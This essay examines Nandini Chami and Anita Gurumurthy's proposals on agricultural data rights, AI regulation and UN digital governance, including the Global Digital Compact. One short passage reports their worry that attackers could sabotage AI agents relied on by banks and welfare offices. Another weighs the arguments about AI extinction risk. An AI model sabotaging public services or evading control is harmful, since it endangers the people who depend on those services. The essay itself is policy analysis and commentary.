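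Gurumurthy, Chami and Lakra (2025), in *Designing an effective data-sharing framework for AgriStack*, accepted that shared data could raise farmers' incomes and help the country prepare for climate change. They wanted binding rules first. (The cover gives May 2025 as the date, although IT for Change files the brief under 2024.)

They mainly argue that farmers should have rights as "data originators", the people whose activity produces the data. These rights would cover readings about soil and moisture, which privacy law usually does not cover because they describe land. They treat Europe's Data Act as a warning because it gives farmers rights over machine data only if they own or lease the machine. A farmer who pays a contractor to harvest a field has no claim to the data the harvester records there. Most Indian farms are small, so a rule that depended on owning smart machinery would leave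 out the farmers it was meant to protect.

India's public land records contain farmers' personal details, and the 2023 data protection law does not cover personal data that is already public. An insurer or lender could use these records to identify vulnerable farmers and offer them worse terms. The 2019 paper describes a similar danger.

Gurumurthy and colleagues proposed different rights for two uses of farmers' data. When a company uses a farmer's data to provide him with a service, he should be able to see the data, refuse each new use, and take his records to a competitor. He could not sign these rights away in a contract. Farmer producer organisations, which farmers form to buy and sell together, could handle requests on his behalf. When researchers or companies analyse data from many farms at once, individual consent is hard to manage, so the public should have a right to know about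 the project, comment on it and audit it.

A new Agriculture Data Access Board would decide who gets the data, checking each request for risks to rights and issuing permits for up to five years. Companies that improved a data set would have to return the improved version to the common pool, so that public records would not simply subsidise private business. The brief also recommends that the government consider making companies hand over data it needs for public purposes, such as responding to crop failures.

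The permits and the duty to give data back come from the EU's plans for sharing health data. In 2021 Gurumurthy and Chami called the European approach ineffective against economic unfairness, but they seem to have found more to use in the EU's newer laws. The European Commission was one of three funders of the research.

This is the most practical of their proposals, and it would give farmers something to bargain with, but it would be slow and expensive to run. Consulting farmers before anyone reuses a public record would be hard in a country with more than 100 million farms. Large companies could also wait for permits more easily than start-ups could. Chami and Gurumurthy note in the brief that Europe exempts small firms from its rule on handing data to public authorities, but their own permit system has no such exemption.

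The proposal would attach rights in soil data to the "farm unit" so that they last when the farm changes hands, but it is unclear whether an owner or a tenant would use them. The shared identity number also makes it harder to divide control of data among public bodies, because any two of them could match their files.

### The 2026 interview

Gurumurthy and Chami spoke to Kalia around the time of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. They criticised the Indian government for a "market-first" approach that treats the fast spread of AI as good in itself. They wanted one law to apply constitutional rights to the use of AI in every sector, with further laws for particular sectors and new bodies to enforce them. India's constitution allows the state to favour disadvantaged groups to make society more equal, and they wanted the AI law to do the same. They said Indian law does not deal with AI systems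 that profile or harm a whole caste, or women as a group.

They also called for continuous assessment of AI products after release, because "harms often show up only after people start using it". The studies of app work that Chami co-wrote support this, since workers discovered many of the penalties by incurring them. But later checks cannot replace a test before release when the harm would be hard to undo. The AgriStack brief calls for screening in advance as well, which is better than relying on later checks alone.

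Gurumurthy and Chami worried about sabotage of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Once banks and welfare offices depend on agents, they argued, an attacker could hold a whole public service hostage. They said the country needed to discuss red lines for where agents may operate, but they did not propose any. By April, S. and Sanjay were using "red lines" more broadly, to cover the conditions in which companies build AI as well as forbidden uses. One of their red lines would rule out exclusive control of computing power or data that keeps newcomers from taking part.

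Chami and Gurumurthy's most ambitious demand was for a binding international framework that treats training data as a commons. They regard the data behind today's models as plunder from shared human knowledge, and think copyright lawsuits have reduced a question about ownership to one about exceptions in the law. They called how to get such a framework "the million-dollar question" and had no answer. The companies and governments that benefit from the present rules would have to agree to one.

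In the 2023 paper, IT for Change did suggest specific measures, including collective licences for creators and a duty on companies to give something back when they build on public data. But Garrido-Merchán (2026) found in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that scholars had given this kind of collective control far less attention than control by markets or states.

Gurumurthy and Chami hoped that the summit had opened some space for an AI vision led by the Global South. The term "Global South" lumps together countries with very different power and technology, according to Radiya-Dixit and Christin's *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?* (2025), which draws on interviews with 20 people who work on AI ethics and global politics. Many of the interviewees felt pressure to use the term because of how research funding works. All 20 spoke English and most had doctorates, so the findings reflect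 the views of people inside the profession.

China is a clear example of this difficulty. The usual UN definition includes it in the Global South, but a July 2026 joint statement by the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance (2026) named Chinese companies alongside American ones as the firms that dominate AI. India is also a hard case, because it has an industry that wants foreign markets and farmers who may need protection from that industry. Gurumurthy and Chami are at their best when they write about caste, or about who owns a harvester, rather than about the Global South as a whole.

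### "Long-termism" and extinction

In the same interview, they urged civil society to reject "long-termism", which they described as belief in "the inevitability of AI's existential risks to humanity becoming a reality". Philosophers such as Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill instead use the word for the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks, because so many people may live then. Someone can hold that view and think AI is unlikely to destroy humanity, and people who care only about those alive today can still fear that it will.

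Gurumurthy and Chami rejected the view that extinction is inevitable, but few of their opponents who take the risk seriously hold that view. Someone who puts the chance at one in twenty has a reason to act because she believes safety research or regulation could lower it, whereas both would be pointless if disaster were certain.

A fairer version of the complaint is about priorities. S. and Sanjay objected that a focus on "AI safety" restricts regulation to technical and "often speculative" risks while existing inequalities continue. But an uncertain risk can still deserve attention if the loss would be permanent, and a government can regulate both working conditions and dangerous models.

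The two camps disagree more seriously about concentration. Gurumurthy and Chami want data and the capacity to build AI to be spread much more widely. Someone worried about extinction may agree that a handful of companies should not hold so much power, but fear that the most dangerous systems will be harder to control once many more people can build them.

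## How has she worked through UN processes and civil-society networks?

Chami has worked to influence UN texts mainly by co-writing papers for expert meetings and speaking on panels. Governments negotiate and adopt these texts, so a researcher at a non-profit has to influence them earlier, while officials are still gathering evidence and revising drafts. IT for Change and its coalitions also answer UN questionnaires and comment on drafts. IT for Change lists more than 35 policy submissions and statements from January 2024 to March 2025, many of them for UN bodies, but it names no individual authors, so none can be attributed to Chami herself.

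Her UN work began much earlier. In January 2013 she took part in a forum on women and technology that UN Women held with the US State Department. In 2014 she and Gurumurthy wrote a background paper for the Post-2015 Women's Coalition, while governments were preparing the goals that became the 2030 Agenda. The 2018 CV from IT for Change lists both the forum and the paper.

### The Commission on the Status of Women

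The Commission on the Status of Women (CSW) chooses a main theme for each annual session. UN Women gathers experts on the theme some months before the session, and their recommendations contribute to a report by the UN Secretary-General. Governments then negotiate "agreed conclusions", which are not legally binding. The session also includes panels, where outside speakers address the delegates but do not draft anything.

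Chami spoke at three events during the March 2018 session, according to IT for Change (2018): a discussion of gender and the media, the launch of the e-government toolkit she had co-led, and an official panel on new ways to measure progress on gender equality. The UN listed her as a senior research associate for the panel, which suggests that she became deputy director later that year.

The panel discussed a shortage of statistics. Its chair said that data existed for less than a quarter of the indicators needed to monitor the gender goals in the 2030 Agenda. "Big data", the records produced when people use phones, bank cards and websites, seemed a cheap way to fill the gap. Chami wanted governments to use it but warned against a "big data dogma", according to the United Nations' *Gender Equality in Land Rights, Ownership Vital to Realizing 2030 Agenda*. Fewer women than men are online, so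 the records underrepresent women. A study of phone use, for example, would miss women without phones. She argued that censuses and other traditional data were still critical, and called for transparency standards and protection of women's privacy.

Several delegates then voiced similar doubts about big data, but this is weak evidence that Chami persuaded them. Steve Macfeely, head of statistics at the UN's trade and development body, had already warned the same audience that such data may not represent the world accurately. A Colombian official was more positive, saying big data had helped his government study violence against women and direct support to victims.

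UN Women invited IT for Change to present a paper at the October 2022 expert meeting on technology and gender equality. Gurumurthy and Chami wrote the paper, which argues for public digital innovation, and UN Women's *CSW67 Expert Group Meeting* (2022) credits them both. Forty-five experts attended the four-day online meeting. The list of participants includes Gurumurthy, who was scheduled to speak on the last day, but not Chami, so Chami's documented role is as co-author.

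The paper clearly influenced the experts' advice. Its phrase "digital sovereignty of peoples and nations" reappears in UN Women's *Report of the Expert Group Meeting* (2022). The report recommends that the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement then in preparation, recognise this sovereignty and commit aid money to digital innovation in the Global South. It also describes the Compact as a first step towards a body of international law. The recommendation has no footnote, but three footnotes on the preceding page cite Gurumurthy and Chami. Another recommendation, for hiring quotas that state agencies would enforce, matches their paper, though the report gives no source for it.

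UN Women asked for the paper and then cited it, which is the best evidence of policy influence in Chami's record. But the report carries a notice that the experts' views in it are not necessarily the UN's.

Much less of the idea appears in what governments agreed. They approved the conclusions in March 2023 after talks that ran late into the night, according to the United Nations' *After Lengthy Negotiations, Commission on Status of Women Concludes 2023 Session* (2023). The conclusions called for much more public and private investment to close the digital gap between women and men, and for safeguards on new technologies, according to a summary by UN Women that does not use the phrase "digital sovereignty". Gurumurthy and Chami's proposal for public digital innovation goes well beyond more investment.

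Even where the conclusions agree with the paper, it is hard to say why, because many other participants also wanted more public money and safer technology. More than 7,000 people took part in the session, and non-governmental groups held about 700 events alongside it.

*The Structural Blindspot* (2023), published in the online magazine Bot Populi before the session, criticized the draft conclusions for reducing equality to getting women online and designing technology with them in mind. It called for binding duties on technology companies and a right for women to share in the benefits of pooled data. Bot Populi publishes much of IT for Change's writing, but Chami is not known to have written this article.

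### The networks

Chami's clearest leading role in a network was in the Digital Justice Project, which she co-led for IT for Change with the feminist network Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era (DAWN). In 2018 she, Gurumurthy and C. Alemany Bilirou wrote the project's first issue paper, on gender equality in the digital economy. A second paper, "Delusions of digital trade and illusions of gender equality", was due to follow.

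Digital trade rules are clauses in trade agreements that limit how governments can regulate online business. A typical clause stops a government from making foreign companies store data inside the country, and another stops it from making companies hand over the source code of their software. Rules like these would block part of what Gurumurthy and Chami propose for data. A trade agreement is also harder to change than an ordinary law, because the other countries have to consent.

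According to the 2022 expert report, online trade can help women traders reach foreign customers, as its supporters say, but women are more likely to drop out of e-commerce because they tend to have fewer digital skills and less free time. This supports the sceptical view that open markets are not enough, but it doesn't show that restrictions on data would help these women.

Chami spoke at a conference on digital trade in Africa, held in Addis Ababa in mid-2018. The UN Economic Commission for Africa and the UN human rights office organised it with the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation. She and Gurumurthy also wrote a paper for the organisers' collection.

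She seems to have been a contributor in other networks. In July 2015 she attended Imagine a Feminist Internet, a meeting convened by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network for internet rights. In 2017 APC published a paper by Gurumurthy and Chami that proposed a feminist framework for action on digital technology. She was linked to Women's Rights Online, a network run by the World Wide Web Foundation, through the study of violence against women in India and Bangladesh.

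The A+ Alliance, which campaigns for algorithms that treat women fairly, lists Chami in its global directory. Her entry, under IT for Change, describes her impact as "infusing feminist perspectives" into policy debates on data governance and digital trade. This describes her aims and is not independent evidence that she changed a policy.

Her position in the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition that includes IT for Change, is less clear. At the 2023 Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, Gurumurthy and Amay Korjan represented both IT for Change and the coalition at a session on the Compact. IGF's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice Southern Perspectives* (2023) lists Chami only as deputy director of IT for Change.

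### The Global Digital Compact

The Compact gave these groups a chance to get their ideas into a text for all UN members. The UN had no central body for digital policy, and in their early article *Global Digital Compact*, Gurumurthy and Chami doubted that the agreement would fill the gap. When the Secretary-General set out his plans, Bot Populi's *Pragmatic Deal or Tragic Compromise* criticized him for still relying on platforms to reform themselves.

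In February 2024, the Forum and IT for Change sent a joint statement to the diplomats leading the negotiations. Two months later, Gurumurthy, Chami and colleagues (2024) criticised the draft in *The Global Digital Compact we need for people and the planet*. They wanted public ownership of basic digital infrastructure, action against the concentration of power in the digital economy, fair international rules on data to prevent monopolies, and more democratic policymaking.

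Four people signed that article, so it is not formally the Forum's position. It is still a reasonable guide to what the Forum asked for, because Gurumurthy had represented the coalition and another signatory, M. Muhammed Ashraf, wrote the coalition's reply that August to an open letter from technology leaders. IT for Change's list credits a version in Bot Populi to Ashraf and Gurumurthy alone.

Chami attacked "laissez-faire multistakeholderism" in *The Imperatives of Digital Governance Today*, Bot Populi's August 2024 collection of short statements. In multistakeholder governance, companies, technical experts and civil society make policy alongside governments. Chami compared the current system to the emperor's new clothes, because everyone praised it while large technology companies captured the bodies that were supposed to set the rules. She hoped the Compact would lead to a "human rights-based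 digital constitutionalism", or basic legal limits on power in the digital world.

This is one of the few statements on global policy that Chami signed alone. In it, she makes the fair point that a large company can afford to send staff to every consultation, while most non-profits can't. But IT for Change is also heard through open consultations, and a process limited to governments could silence it sooner than the companies, which can lobby ministers at home. IT for Change usually answers that outside groups should contribute and governments should decide. That would work only if governments listened to the groups with the least money, and Chami's own research in Karnataka found that officials often did not.

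Gurumurthy and Chami had become more pessimistic by the fourth revision of the draft. In *Global Digital Compact Back Sliding to a Failed Free Market Playbook*, published by Bot Populi in August 2024, they compared the draft with the free-market policies that the economist Joseph Stiglitz blames for polarisation and environmental damage. They argued that leaving digital development to the market had not spread its gains to poorer people, and that companies had failed to govern themselves.

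UN members adopted the Compact on 22 September as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement on international cooperation. Komaitis (2024) recounted in *A brave new reality after the UN's Global Digital Compact* that Russia tried to derail the talks at the last minute. The Compact is a political commitment, so governments cannot enforce it in court, and it mostly calls on companies to act responsibly. But it provides for a UN working group on data governance, where critics can continue to argue about who should control data.

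Gender equality is one of the Compact's core principles, as IT for Change noted in its commentary. Gurumurthy and Chami had pressed for this, but so had UN Women and many others, and UN agreements often include such a principle. Its inclusion therefore doesn't show that their work influenced the Compact.

Supporters thought the Compact was worth having even without binding rules. In comments on the third revision, the South Centre (2024), an organisation of developing countries that had published the April critique, called the Compact a step towards fairer digital development. It added that the plans would need money to close digital divides. After adoption, its *Global Digital Compact Charting a New Era in Digital Governance* (2025) was more positive, describing the agreement as a breakthrough.

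Several civil-society groups also welcomed the Global Digital Compact. In *UN: Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*, the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 and its partners approved of the use of human rights law and multistakeholder participation, but wanted firmer commitments. They wanted to build on the system that Chami thought had failed. Peter Micek of the digital rights group Access Now took a middle position, saying in CIVICUS's *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights* that it should have done more to hold big technology companies to account.

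The supporters have the better case on what was possible. Strict duties on large technology companies were unlikely because the text needed broad agreement among governments that disagree about the internet, and several of them have such companies to protect. The critics are right that a shared principle does little for a delivery worker or a farmer until a government makes it law.

Gurumurthy and Chami seem to have accepted part of this. In an October article for Bot Populi, they still regretted the weak protection for marginalised people and the lack of a bold plan for data, but said the Compact was "here" with "all its imperfections". They advised civil-society groups to coordinate a strategy to carry out its mandate. The advice was sensible because withdrawing would have left the follow-up to governments and companies.

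### The WSIS+20 review and the UN's work on AI

The next chance to change the system was WSIS+20, the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. Komaitis thought it was a mistake to negotiate the Compact just before this review, which dealt with many of the same issues. The timing also meant that small organisations had to answer two sets of consultations.

In April 2024, the Forum responded to a UN questionnaire for the review, arguing that exclusion had grown despite the summit's promise of a "people-centered" digital future. IT for Change sent its own comments to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, in February 2024 and January 2025. On its website, IT for Change lists the Forum's response and the February 2024 comments on Chami's author page, which suggests that she worked on them, but both are institutional statements. Chami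 and Gurumurthy did sign a 2024 chapter on dignity, equity and justice in a special edition of Global Information Society Watch.

The General Assembly completed the review in December 2025 and made the IGF permanent. This gave the forum more security but no power to make rules, so the UN still lacks a central body for digital policy, a gap Gurumurthy and Chami had pointed out.

The Compact also led to two new UN bodies on AI, an international scientific panel and a regular global dialogue between governments and others. The Forum answered a UN survey on their design in February 2025. In 2024, IT for Change commented on an earlier UN advisory body's AI report, with separate papers on data and gender. Chami works on both subjects and may well have contributed, but IT for Change's list gives no names, and she is not known to be named on any submission about the panel or the dialogue.
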